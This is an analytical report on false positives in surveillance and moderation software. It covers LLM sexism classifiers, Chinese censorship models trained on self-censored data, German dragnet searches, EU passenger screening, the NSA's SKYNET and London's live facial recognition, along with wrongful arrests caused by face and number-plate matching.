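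Counter-speech is harder for software to classify because it uses the words and tone of what it opposes. GPT-4 mistook quotation for endorsement in about a fifth of replies to hate speech (Section 1). Dutta and Banducci (2025), in *Online Anti-sexist Speech*, studied the same difficulty in political argument. They collected tweets about women in the British Parliament around political controversies in 2022, and annotators labelled 1,343 of them as sexist, anti-sexist or neither. Five small open models then sorted tweets into the same three categories, using four styles of instruction.

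None of the models did well. With one set of instructions, Mistral-7B classified 84% of the tweets correctly, but its average detection rate across the three categories (sexist, anti-sexist and neither) was 46%. A program that answered "neither" every time would have averaged 33%. The models often labelled anti-sexist tweets sexist, including one that accused Conservatives of resorting to "misogynist slurs" because they were terrified of an opponent. They also misread irony. One tweet reported with delight that the French press was calling a politician "The Iron Weathercock", a joke about changing one's mind, and models labelled it both sexist and anti-sexist. They treated several sarcastic tweets as harmless although the annotators considered them sexist.

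Dutta and Banducci's averages combine the three categories, so they do not give a false positive rate for anti-sexist tweets alone, but their monthly results are suggestive. The models overestimated the number of sexist and anti-sexist tweets most clearly in April, after a newspaper reported a claim that Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, had crossed and uncrossed her legs to distract the prime minister. Such a scandal produces a lot of angry counter-speech within a few days, so software that misreads that style of writing will make many mistakes in a short time.

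### Training a censor on censored speech

The classifiers in these tests learned mostly from people who could write fairly freely, but a censor's classifier learns from people who could not. In 2018 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued that AI might make the concentration of information, once a handicap for dictatorships, an advantage. The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a reason to doubt this, and Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, describes the experiment in detail.

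Some authoritarian governments run opinion polls that only officials may read, because frightened people hide their views in public. Yang hypothesised that this self-censorship would also leave gaps in the data used to train a censor's software. An early version of the paper calls this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma"; its abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang later called it the "authoritarian data problem", a term Nathan Law also uses.

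Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter, and scored them for political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company had used, so the experiment came close to real censorship practice. *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, and fell furthest during political crises, when a government most needs the software to work. Yang's explanation is that people speak more openly in a crisis, so the software has to classify opinions that were missing from its training data.

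Adding more Weibo posts hardly helped. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not supply the posts that nobody dares to write. Yang then added posts on similar subjects by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese government did not censor. According to Farrell, this improved accuracy significantly, because the model could learn from the kind of language people avoided on Weibo. Free speech abroad can therefore help a government censor its own citizens more effectively.

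Posts on foreign platforms are an imperfect substitute for domestic ones. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Chinese users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and words that sound like banned ones, and that political language on foreign platforms differs from theirs. Chinese speakers on Twitter are also unusual, since many live abroad and those in China have to get around the state's internet blocks, so they may not write as a factory worker in Henan would during a protest.

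A survey supports Yang's premise, at least. In *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), 90.4% of 523 Chinese social media users said they censored themselves to some degree. Their reasons included keeping their posts and accounts from being deleted and avoiding a police summons. They took more care when reposting than when commenting. That may make the teacher's problem worse, because a classifier needs examples of people repeating someone else's words in order to disagree with them.

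However, the experiment provides more evidence about missed dissent than about false positives. Accuracy combines the two errors, and the crisis results mainly concern critical posts that the software fails to recognise. Self-censorship could plausibly cause wrong flags too, for example if almost every post that still mentions a protest is either propaganda or something the censors removed, but testing this would need a separate measurement.

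Censorship software can still be useful despite the data problem. In 2019 Ng, Feldman and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which Weibo posts would be censored, using only the language of the posts, and it was right 88.5% of the time. They had gathered the posts by following sensitive topics and users, so the figure does not apply to everyday traffic. Still, the result suggests that routine censorship follows patterns a fairly simple program can learn.

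A general-purpose language model learns from a large part of the internet, so its training data may already include much of the uncensored Chinese text that Yang had to add in the earlier experiment. But it will include censored Chinese text too. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) compares word associations learned from Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese online encyclopedia, with those learned from Chinese Wikipedia, and finds very different associations for ideas such as democracy and collective action. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLM* (Amed and Knockel, 2025) warns that language models trained on censored text are more likely to produce answers that agree with the state.

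Yang and Roberts (2023) argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* that uncensored posts help autocracies build better censors, while censored text can affect models built in democracies. A company that moderates Chinese posts with an American model could unknowingly apply some of the Chinese state's assumptions.

### Faces and movement

A face may not show what the software is looking for. Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019). They accepted that software can detect facial movements, such as a lowered brow, but objected to inferring an emotion from them. Angry people often do not scowl, and people often scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. The link between expression and emotion also varies with the situation and the culture.

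In a hypothetical crowd, 5% of people are angry, and 30% of the angry people and 10% of everyone else are scowling. A camera that detected scowls perfectly would flag 11% of the crowd. Only about one in seven of the people flagged would be angry, and the camera would miss 70% of the angry people. A better camera would not improve these results, because scowling is poor evidence of anger.

Many tests do not show how software misreads ordinary behaviour, because researchers often show the software, or human judges, photographs of people who have posed an expression on request. High scores show that the software has learned what an angry face conventionally looks like, not that it can recognise anger in someone walking past a camera. Even correctly identifying an expression would not reveal disloyalty, since a man who scowls during a leader's speech may be a dissident or may have the sun in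 his eyes.

Movement is also hard to interpret. Software can recognise someone on a watchlist by their gait, or manner of walking. That is a matching task, like recognising a face, whereas calling a movement "suspicious" is a claim about intention. Someone who paces outside a ministry for half an hour may be preparing an attack or waiting for a late friend, and the two can look identical on film. Camera systems can misidentify even a narrowly defined act such as holding a phone at the wheel, and some drivers have been fined over an innocent gesture.

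It is also hard to obtain reliable labels for such software. In 2013 the US Government Accountability Office examined an airport programme in which officers looked for signs of deception in passengers' behaviour. It concluded from the research that people can detect deception this way no better than chance, or only slightly better. Annotators who watch security footage are therefore unlikely to know which passengers had something to hide. Researchers can instead tell some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth, so that they know the correct labels in advance. But a volunteer told to lie risks nothing, and may behave quite differently from a frightened traveller, whether or not that traveller is lying.

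### Test items and real traffic

The error rates in these tests do not transfer directly to a working system. Half of Safety-Flag's items are harmful, and with that mix 89% of GPT-5.4 mini's flags would be correct. If 2% of items were harmful, as in the example of the teacher's slogan, about 14% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. If the target were as rare as organisers in the country of 10 million (1 in 10,000 people), about 1 flag in 1,200 would be correct.

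Benign items in real traffic are probably easier to classify than those in the test, although these figures are based on the assumption that they are equally difficult. One of Safety-Flag's collections consists of prompts designed to trick software into excessive caution, whereas most private messages are about dinner or work. The false positive rate could therefore be much lower in everyday use. It could then rise sharply during a protest, when many harmless messages contain alarming words, so a single test score cannot represent both conditions.

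Hu calculates which model would have the lowest weighted error total at different proportions of harmful items. If false alarms and misses count equally and 5% of items are harmful, OLMo is the best of the six main general-purpose models, even though it misses over half of the harmful items. It would make about 12 errors per 100 items. Software that flagged nothing would make only 5, so an operator who weighted the errors equally would do best to switch the system off.

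The labels are uncertain too. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour*, GPT-4.1 scored each text on six scales, and a formula turned the scores into the "correct" answers. Five people with research backgrounds in language processing then labelled 200 of the texts. On average, any two of them agreed 70% of the time about offensive language and 71% of the time about intent. People could disagree, for example, about a user who asks which piracy websites to avoid most. The test treats this user as innocent, but the user may want a list of piracy websites. With this much disagreement, a difference of a few points between two models means little.

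When two of three expert annotators agreed on a tweet's label and the third disagreed, Dutta and Banducci used the third annotator's label. They made this unusual choice to preserve minority views, which is reasonable in a study of how people interpret sexism. But a model could agree with two of the three experts and still be marked wrong, so some of the reported errors may not be errors.

Using another model to check the labels may not solve this. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Overall, the models agreed well with the original labels, scoring 0.89 and 0.87. On items from one collection, Aegis, they scored only 0.68 and 0.61 against the original labels but 0.91 against each other. Either the original labels contain mistakes or the two models share a bias, and their agreement alone doesn't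 show which.

In a test of political censorship, the labels may simply record what a company's censors would remove. If those censors would have removed the teacher's post because it contained the slogan, flagging her would count as a success.

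## Results of screening whole populations by records and associations

The tests of language software used items that people had already labelled. When a state screens its own population by travel, phone use and contacts, nobody knows the right answers in advance. The public learns how many flags were wrong only if officials investigate them and publish the results. Germany and the European Union have published such results, and leaked slides give some figures for an American system in Pakistan.

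### How contacts and habits become a score

Association scoring begins with records such as phone logs, flight bookings and address registers. Software links people who call each other, travel together or live at the same address. It then calculates figures for each person, such as how many suspects they have called or how often they have changed phones, and gives a high score to people whose figures resemble those of known suspects. Some agencies write the profile by hand instead of having software learn it from known suspects.

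If a suspect has 100 contacts and each of them has 100 more, about 10,000 people are within two calls of the suspect. A schoolteacher probably has phone numbers for all her pupils' parents. If one of those parents organises for a banned movement, she is one call away from an organiser, and the other parents are two calls away.

Many ordinary people look suspicious in such data. Journalists call militants to interview them. Relatives share a phone, so one man's calls appear in his brother's record. Families who flee a bombardment change addresses and often phones.

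Displacement can also lead software to count the same evidence twice. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 is a militant, and 60% of militants but only 1% of other people change phones often. Frequent changes of phone then raise the probability that someone is a militant from 0.01% to 0.6%. Suppose also that 60% of militants and 3% of other people change address often. Software that treats the two habits as independent would calculate a probability of 11% for someone with both. But if everyone who changes phones often also changes address often, the address adds no information and the correct probability is still 0.6%.

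### Germany's search for "sleepers"

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it emerged that some of the attackers had lived in Germany. Police forces across the country then looked for "sleepers", terrorists who live inconspicuously until they act. They used a *Rasterfahndung*, or dragnet search, which filters records by fixed criteria without machine learning. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 4 April 2006* lists the criteria: male, aged 18 to 40, Muslim, a current or former student, and from a country with a mostly Muslim population.

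In the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, a local court ordered universities, residents' registration offices and the national register of foreigners to hand over data on men in roughly that age range. The police received about 5.2 million records, of which 11,004, or about 1 in 475, matched the full profile. Nationally, the Federal Criminal Police Office collected about 32,000 matching records and compared them with other files, including lists of licensed pilots and people who needed security clearance under nuclear law. By the time of the ruling, more than four years later, the search had not identified any sleepers.

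As far as anyone knows, all of the roughly 32,000 flags in the search for terrorist sleepers were false positives. The profile described a large group of people, and nothing in it distinguished a terrorist from any other Muslim student. The result does not show how many sleepers the search missed, since there may have been none to find.

The Court explained that if sleepers conform completely, the police have no suspicious behaviour to search for, so the criteria have to be vague, and inconspicuous behaviour itself becomes a criterion. An innocent student could therefore do nothing to look less like a sleeper.

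A Moroccan student at Duisburg University brought the case and won because the lower courts had allowed the search without a specific danger, such as signs that someone was preparing an attack. The general threat after September 2001 was not enough. The search's failure did not decide the case, because the Court accepted that a method can be suitable even if it produces useful intelligence in comparatively few cases. The Court also counted harms short of arrest, such as a higher risk of further investigation and the stigma for Muslims once the search became public. This means that, in the threshold formula, a false positive did harm even when no penalty followed.

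### Air passengers

European airlines send booking data to a police unit in each country, which automatically compares it with police databases and with patterns of suspicious travel. Officials then check each match individually. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2022) noted in case C-817/19 that officials had found the match to be wrong for "at least five out of six" of the people identified in 2018 and 2019.

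The figure comes from a European Commission review (2020). By its percentages, officials rejected 84% of matches in 2018 and 81% in 2019, so the Court's wording slightly overstates the error for the second year. Germany has published newer counts in the Bundestag's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025) and *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), which both contain the government's answers to questions from the party Die Linke.

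| | Matches per 10,000 passengers | Confirmed per 10,000 passengers | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 25 | 4 | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 59 | 11 | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 14 | 6 | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 14 | 6 | 41% |

The share of matches that German officials confirm seems to have risen since 2022, when they confirmed only 87,845 of 441,608, or 20%, according to an earlier Bundestag document. But the newer figures combine repeated matches for the same passenger and flight into one case, so some of the increase may come from the change in counting.

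Many of the errors are mistakes of identity. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) explains that the software often matches people with similarly spelled names, and that airline bookings often lack a date of birth. A traveller who shares a name with a wanted man therefore can't be told apart from him until an official checks the match.

The travel patterns are closer to association scoring. The Commission's examples include booking through an agency that traffickers are known to use, taking a longer and more expensive route than a tourist would, and carrying luggage that does not suit the length of the trip. A woman who flies a roundabout route to visit her sister, with a large suitcase full of presents, could meet two of these criteria. The patterns have also led police to real criminals, including a previously unknown passenger carrying 4 kg of heroin, who matched criteria based on earlier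 smugglers. Such successes do not show how many innocent travellers matched the same criteria.

The German counts also show almost nothing about how well software picks out suspicious people who aren't already listed. In October 2025 the police and customs had 83 patterns in use, but patterns produced only 4,615 of the 247,042 matches that year, under 2%. The government reports one total for confirmed matches, without separating pattern matches from database matches, so the 41% mostly reflects how well the software finds listed names.

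A confirmed match also does not mean that the passenger has done anything wrong. Many of the cases that German officials passed on in 2025 concerned objects rather than people, which would include passports reported stolen. In 12,819 cases, officers met the passenger, confirmed that he or she was the person listed, and acted on the listing. They made 1,556 arrests, about one for every 159 matches. Arrests are too strict a measure of success, because many listings only require police to carry out a check or find out where someone is staying. The share of flags that are "correct" could be 41% or 0.6%, depending on which outcome counts.

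The Court of Justice upheld the EU system, provided that states interpret its rules narrowly. It reasoned that false positives limited the system's usefulness but did not destroy it, since screening had already identified some dangerous passengers, and that much depended on the individual review. EDRi's *CJEU Advocate General states that PNR Directive does not violate fundamental rights* argues that a high error rate was to be expected because the targets are so rare. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because missing dates of birth also produce false matches, a problem airlines could fix.

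### SKYNET

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that looked for Al Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone metadata, which show who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. It became public through slides leaked by Edward Snowden. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* reports that the NSA had records on 55 million phone users and described each with 80 variables.

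To test the software, the agency used seven known terrorists and a random sample of 100,000 phone users. It trained the software on six of the terrorists and checked whether the software could find the seventh among the ordinary users. The false positive rate was 0.18% when the threshold was set so that the software missed half the targets. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculates that, at this rate, the software would wrongly flag about 99,000 people out of 55 million. The slides also give a rate of 0.008% in certain instances, which would mean 4,400 people.

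The share of flags that are correct depends on the number of couriers, which nobody outside the agency knows. If there were 1,000 and the software found half of them, 500 flags would be correct. That is 0.5% of all flags at the higher false positive rate and 10% at the lower one. For half the flags to be correct, there would have to have been 198,000 couriers in Pakistan at the higher rate or 8,800 at the lower one.

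The test was too small to support such precise rates. In a sample of 100,000, a rate of 0.008% is only eight people, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. Seven terrorists are far too few to measure what share the software misses, and the next courier might behave differently from all seven.

Mic's *The NSA's Skynet Is Sounding More and More Like the Skynet* also quotes Patrick Ball, a data scientist at a human rights organisation, who objected that the results would be "ridiculously optimistic" if the agency had tested the software on the records used to train it. The agency held back the seventh terrorist from training each time, so this objection applies mainly to the ordinary users. If the software had already been trained to class those 100,000 people as harmless, it would flag a smaller share of them than of the millions outside the training data.

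One of the people on the slides was Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist* (2015) describes a slide from June 2012 with his photograph, a terrorist watchlist number, the label "member of Al-Qa'ida" and a note that he worked for Al Jazeera. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden and other Al Qaeda leaders and, according to Nextgov, often travelled to conflict areas. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that the agency was treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

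Zaidan's case also suggests how an agency can overlook a false positive. Because he was on a watchlist, an analyst who compared the software's results with that list would have counted him as a success. The agency knew his profession but did not remove the label.

Commentators disagreed about what the slides prove. Ars Technica reported in a February 2016 headline that SKYNET "may be killing thousands of innocent people". Gerwitz (2016), in *Bureaucratic Agency*, called this sensationalist and objected that the article relied on a single data scientist. He preferred the Guardian's more cautious account, which described the method as a fairly normal way to sift large amounts of data. Mic reported that it was unknown whether a person checked the results before they reached those planning drone strikes.

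Gerwitz has the stronger argument about deaths. The figure of 99,000 depends on the agency having applied the test threshold to all 55 million people, and the headline depends on it having also acted on the flags. The slides don't show that it did either. Analysts may have looked only at the few highest scores. If so, the error rate across the whole population matters much less than who was at the top of the list. But Zaidan, a journalist, ranked highly, so even a cautious use of the scores would have led analysts to him.

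### Lavender

Lavender, the Israeli system that reportedly treated frequent changes of phone and address as signs of militancy, has a much lower reported error rate. Israeli journalists, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported in 2024 that about 10% of the people it marked as militants were wrongly marked. The military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants, described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts verified the targets. Sania and colleagues, who include Lavender among their six cases, acknowledge gaps in the public information on such covert systems.

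If the report is right, Lavender's precision is 90%. Out of every 10,000 people marked, 1,000 would be marked wrongly, and the reported 20-second checks would probably catch few of them. The 90% figure depends on how the officers decided who was a militant. If they relied on the same phone records as the software, they would have repeated some of its mistakes and counted them as correct.

### Rare and less rare targets

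In the country of 10 million, just under 1% of flags were correct. None of the roughly 32,000 flags from the German dragnet search were correct. If there were 1,000 couriers, SKYNET's figures would mean that between 0.5% and 10% of its flags were correct. Passenger screening and Lavender reportedly did much better, which may seem to contradict the theory.

Most of the difference could come from the base rate. In 2019 at least 11 in 10,000 EU air passengers were correct matches, because police databases list many people for many reasons. The false positive rate was about 0.5%. If a state used software with the same false positive rate to look for a group as rare as the organisers, 1 in 10,000, and found nearly all of them, only about 2% of its flags would be correct.

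The same calculation can be applied to Lavender using invented figures. If 5% of the people screened were militants and the software identified 80% of them, a precision of 90% would require a false positive rate of about 0.5%. With the same error rates, precision would fall below 2% if only 1 in 10,000 people screened were a target. A government that used such software to find dissidents in peacetime could not expect the reported 90%, even if the error rates stayed the same.

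These comparisons cover only people who were flagged. A smuggler who is not on any list and books an ordinary return ticket produces no match, so he does not appear in the passenger statistics.

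## Error counts and wrongful stops from police cameras

Police know more about errors in face matching than in most other surveillance software, because an officer can usually check a match by asking for identification. In London, fewer than one in 200 alerts was wrong in the year to September 2025. In the United States, police have arrested at least fourteen people after face searches wrongly identified them. The records differ so much mainly because London police use cameras to find people on a watchlist in a passing crowd, while the American police were trying to identify an unknown person.

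### How a live match works

Before a deployment, police compile a watchlist with a photograph of each person. The software converts every photograph into a template, a set of numbers that describes the face. It does the same for each face that passes the camera and scores how similar that template is to each one on the watchlist. If the highest score exceeds a set threshold, the software sends an alert. According to British Transport Police, the force for the railways, an officer then compares the camera image with the person and decides whether to speak to them. The force immediately deletes the templates of people who cause no alert, but keeps the ordinary camera footage for 31 days.

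London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses a facial recognition watchlist of about 17,000 people. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that most of the pictures are custody photographs, because stills from security cameras are not accurate enough. The Met's usual threshold for a match is a similarity score of 0.64. NIST, the American standards institute that tests face-matching software, warns that similarity scores are not probabilities. The score of the teacher's post is not a probability either.

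### Testing the software on a real street

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) shows how researchers measure false negatives and false positives. In 2022, 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked among the ordinary crowd past police cameras in London and Cardiff, about ten times each. The laboratory later ran the video through Corsight's software twice. In one run, the watchlist included the volunteers' photographs, so any failure to recognise them was a false negative. In the other, it contained only about 180,000 custody photographs of other people, so any alert on a volunteer was a false positive.

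| Threshold | Listed volunteers recognised | False alerts in 3,988 walks, list of 180,000 | Expected rate with a list of 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 94% | 48 | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 92% | 21 | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89% | 7 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 87% | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83% | 0 | below 1 in 20,000 |

The laboratory calculated the last column by dividing its measured rates by ten. It assumed that a face compared with ten times as many photographs has about ten times as many chances of resembling one of them. The figure of 1 in 5,700 is based on just seven false alerts, involving three people.

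The recognition rates may overstate how well the system works in ordinary use, because the laboratory used photographs taken on the same day as the walks, whereas a real custody picture can be years old, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones. Even under these conditions, recognition at threshold 55 varied from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% on another at Piccadilly Circus.

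NIST's tests use still photographs and produce much lower error rates. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, with the threshold set to allow one false positive per 1,000 searches. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result in NIST's ranking in August. But NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that missed matches depend strongly on image quality, so a high rank is weak evidence that the software can correctly match a blurred still from a petrol station.

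### Differences between groups

With a watchlist of 180,000 and a threshold of 40, Corsight's software wrongly matched Black women on 10.2% of their walks and white women on 0.2%. With a watchlist of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the expected rate of wrong matches for Black women was about 1 in 375, and the laboratory judged this setting inequitable. British police guidance suggests keeping this rate below 1 in 1,000.

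The laboratory called the software equitable at thresholds of 55 and above because the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. This is weak evidence, because only three people had false alerts at 55 (an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man), too few to show whether the groups' rates differ. The clear differences at lower thresholds suggest that some difference remains at 55, although it would harm far fewer people.

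The make-up of the watchlist also affects who is wrongly matched. People who are wrongly matched usually resemble the listed person and are often of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list with many young Black men will tend to produce false alerts on young Black men. This cannot fully explain the laboratory's results, because its list had roughly equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces. In a large 2019 study, NIST found similar differences, with many programs wrongly matching photographs of African American and Asian people 10 to 100 times as often as those of white people.

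### London's ten false alerts

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Metropolitan Police's cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and produced 2,077 alerts, ten of which officers found to be false. The force's press release, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, reported a false alert rate of "just 0.0003%", which is the number of false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. This is close to the false positive rate because almost nobody scanned was on the watchlist. The share of alerts that were false was 0.48%, or about one in 208.

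The theory of rare targets explains why both figures are good. At least 2,067 of the faces, or about 1 in 1,500, belonged to people on the list. The false positive rate was about 1 in 315,000, some 200 times lower, so correct alerts greatly outnumbered false ones. At the rate expected of Corsight's software at threshold 55, the Met would have had about 550 false alerts, a fifth of its total. At the 1 in 1,000 rate mentioned in the police guidance, it would have had about 3,100 false alerts, more than half of its total.

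The technology has improved a great deal. South West Londoner calculates from the deployment records that false alerts fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020, when the Met used the cameras only a few times, to 0.56% in 2025.

As with air passengers, a correct match often leads to no arrest. The Met made 962 arrests in the year, fewer than half the number of alerts. Some people are on the list because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers stop them to check that they comply. They can be stopped repeatedly without having done anything new, and the false alert count leaves out these stops because the software recognised them correctly.

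### Eight of the ten were Black

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that the imbalance was not statistically significant.

Even with only ten false alerts, a split of eight to two can be informative. Suppose that 30% of the people scanned were Black, a larger share than in any London borough at the 2021 census. If false alerts fell on people at random, the chance that at least eight of ten would fall on Black people would be about 1 in 630. That chance would reach 5%, the conventional threshold for statistical significance, only if about half of the people scanned were Black. The crowd on a high street can differ from the borough's residents, but probably not by that much. It seems more likely that the Met's system wrongly flags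 Black people more often, whether because of the software or because of who is on the list.

The risk from a single scan is tiny in either case. Even if only 500,000 of the faces scanned belonged to Black people, eight false alerts would be about 1 for every 60,000 faces. But people who live near a frequent deployment site pass the cameras many times, and the Met sends its vans mostly to places with high recorded crime.

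Officers did not stop four of the ten people, and spoke to the others for less than five minutes each. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, but an arrest count leaves out cases like the earlier stop of Shaun Thompson. In February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge wrongly matched him with someone on the list. He showed officers several identity documents, but South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. The documents should have ended the stop almost at once. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the cameras in court, but the court found the policy lawful, according to the force's announcement, *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*.

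### More cameras, and an empty net on the railway

The Metropolitan Police used the cameras much more in 2026. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists 248 deployments up to 7 September, and the rows add up to about 4.07 million faces.

| | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
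| Met, January to 7 September 2026 | about 4.07 million | 2,435 | 13 | 0.0003% | 0.53% |
| Railway stations, February to July 2026 | over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0002% | 100% |

The newer record lists another 38 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of them were mistakes, 2.1% of alerts would be wrong, which is still low but four times the published figure. The record also contains clerical errors. For one deployment at King's Cross in May, it lists three alerts and three arrests but does not class any of the alerts as true or false.

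Good records matter because outsiders cannot check the matches themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited several forces in 2026 and told police across England and Wales to use its findings to improve. The regulator warned that a false match can lead to a wrongful intervention, accusation or arrest.

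*London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that British Transport Police spent about £320,000 on a railway trial of the same type of camera. The trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, with one false match and no arrests directly from face matching. The false match was the only alert, but the false alert rate was still lower than the Met's.

A Met pilot in Croydon scanned almost as many people, over 470,000, and also produced one false alert. But the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests there. The difference was in how many listed people the cameras recognised.

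British Transport Police told Jaffer (*Londoners wary of Live Facial Recognition rollout*) that it had set a high threshold to avoid misidentification. Its list was also limited to people linked to serious offences, which may be the more important reason. In the laboratory's test, Corsight's software still recognised 83% of listed volunteers at a threshold high enough to remove all false alerts, although the railway uses NEC's software. Perhaps hardly anyone on the list took a train from those stations on those days. Nobody can tell, because the force does not know how many listed people its cameras missed.

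Officers at the stations did make 13 arrests by ordinary means. *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial* (Carter, 2026) quotes Sampson, the former biometrics commissioner, who argues that a shop can count facial recognition as a success if known thieves stay away, but police who use it to catch people have to catch some. Transport for London (2026) still supported extending the trial to Underground stations in August.

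### Searching for an unknown face

Police also use face matching after a crime. An investigator searches a large database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect, often from a security camera. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that British forces made 3,360 such searches of the national police database in 2014, nearly 20,000 in 2021 and 85,000 in 2022, after an upgrade to the software.

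These searches are more likely to go wrong, partly because the databases are so large. Corsight expected a false match rate of 1 in 5,700 for a list of 18,000. If false matches grow in proportion to the number of photographs, about one in ten searches of a database of 10 million would return a stranger's face when the person sought is not in it. That calculation assumes pictures as good as those from the test cameras, but crime scene stills are often dark, blurred or taken from above. Many police systems also have no strict threshold. They return a list of the most similar faces, however weak the resemblance, and leave the choice to the investigator.

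The second problem comes when police try to confirm the match. In a live deployment, the person is standing in front of the officer and can show an identity card. After a search, the investigator has only a name, and an identity card would confirm only that the person is the one the software picked. Investigators therefore often show the photograph to a witness. But the software picked that photograph because it looks like the culprit, and an honest witness may well pick it for the same reason, so the witness is not an independent check.

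### Porcha Woodruff's arrest

In January 2023 a man in Detroit reported that he had been robbed and carjacked at gunpoint. A woman later returned his phone to a petrol station, where a camera filmed her. A detective had the footage searched with facial recognition software, which returned a 2015 police photograph of Porcha Woodruff, although the state had a newer picture from her driving licence. Police put the old photograph in a line-up of six, and the victim picked it out.

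Police obtained a warrant on that evidence. Six officers came to Woodruff's door one February morning while she was getting her children ready for school. She was eight months pregnant and asked whether they were joking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* notes that the surveillance footage showed a suspect who was not pregnant. Woodruff spent 11 hours in detention before her release on a $100,000 bond. She then went to hospital, where doctors treated her for dehydration. Prosecutors dropped the case in March.

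Several people could have prevented the arrest. The detective could have looked at the recent licence photograph, or asked the victim whether the offender was heavily pregnant. The officers at the door could see that the woman they were arresting was, but they were there to carry out a warrant, not to review the match. Detroit has since tightened its rules for such line-ups.

In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counted fourteen wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and more have come to light since. The Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine a month earlier. The gap between two careful counts made so close together is a sign that the evidence is patchy.

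Shops have made similar mistakes. The Federation describes how staff at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which used face matching to spot suspected shoplifters, confronted customers, banned some from the stores and searched an 11-year-old girl because of false matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted that false positives were more common in shops that served mainly Black and Asian communities.

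### Number plates and a bag of crisps

Reading a number plate is simpler than recognising a face, but one wrong character can point to a different car. The federal appeals court ruling in *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014) describes a typical chain of errors. One night in 2009, a police camera misread a 3 as a 7 on Denise Green's plate. The plate with the 7 belonged to a stolen grey truck, but Green was driving a burgundy Lexus. The camera's photograph was too blurred to read. The officer in the camera car radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who correctly confirmed that the truck was stolen. The officer who stopped Green assumed that his colleague had checked the plate itself. Police pointed guns at her, handcuffed her and made her kneel. The court held that a jury could find the stop unlawful.

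Misreads of this kind are not rare. In a trial by the police of Vallejo, California, which Jason Potts described in *Police Chief* magazine in 2018, more than a third of plate alerts were misreads. Newer readers are probably more accurate, but that does not help when the list is wrong or incomplete. In Aurora, Colorado, in 2020, police held a woman and four girls at gunpoint because her car had the same plate number as a stolen motorcycle from Montana, even though her plate was from a different state. Some of the girls lay face down on the tarmac in handcuffs, and the city later paid the family $1.9 million.

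Other cameras look for objects. In October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting outside his school in Baltimore County after football practice. Software from Omnilert classified the crumpled bag of Doritos he had been holding as a possible gun. The school district's security staff looked at the images, saw no weapon and cancelled the alert. The principal, who did not know the alert had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed police arrived in several cars, ordered Allen to his knees, handcuffed him and searched him.

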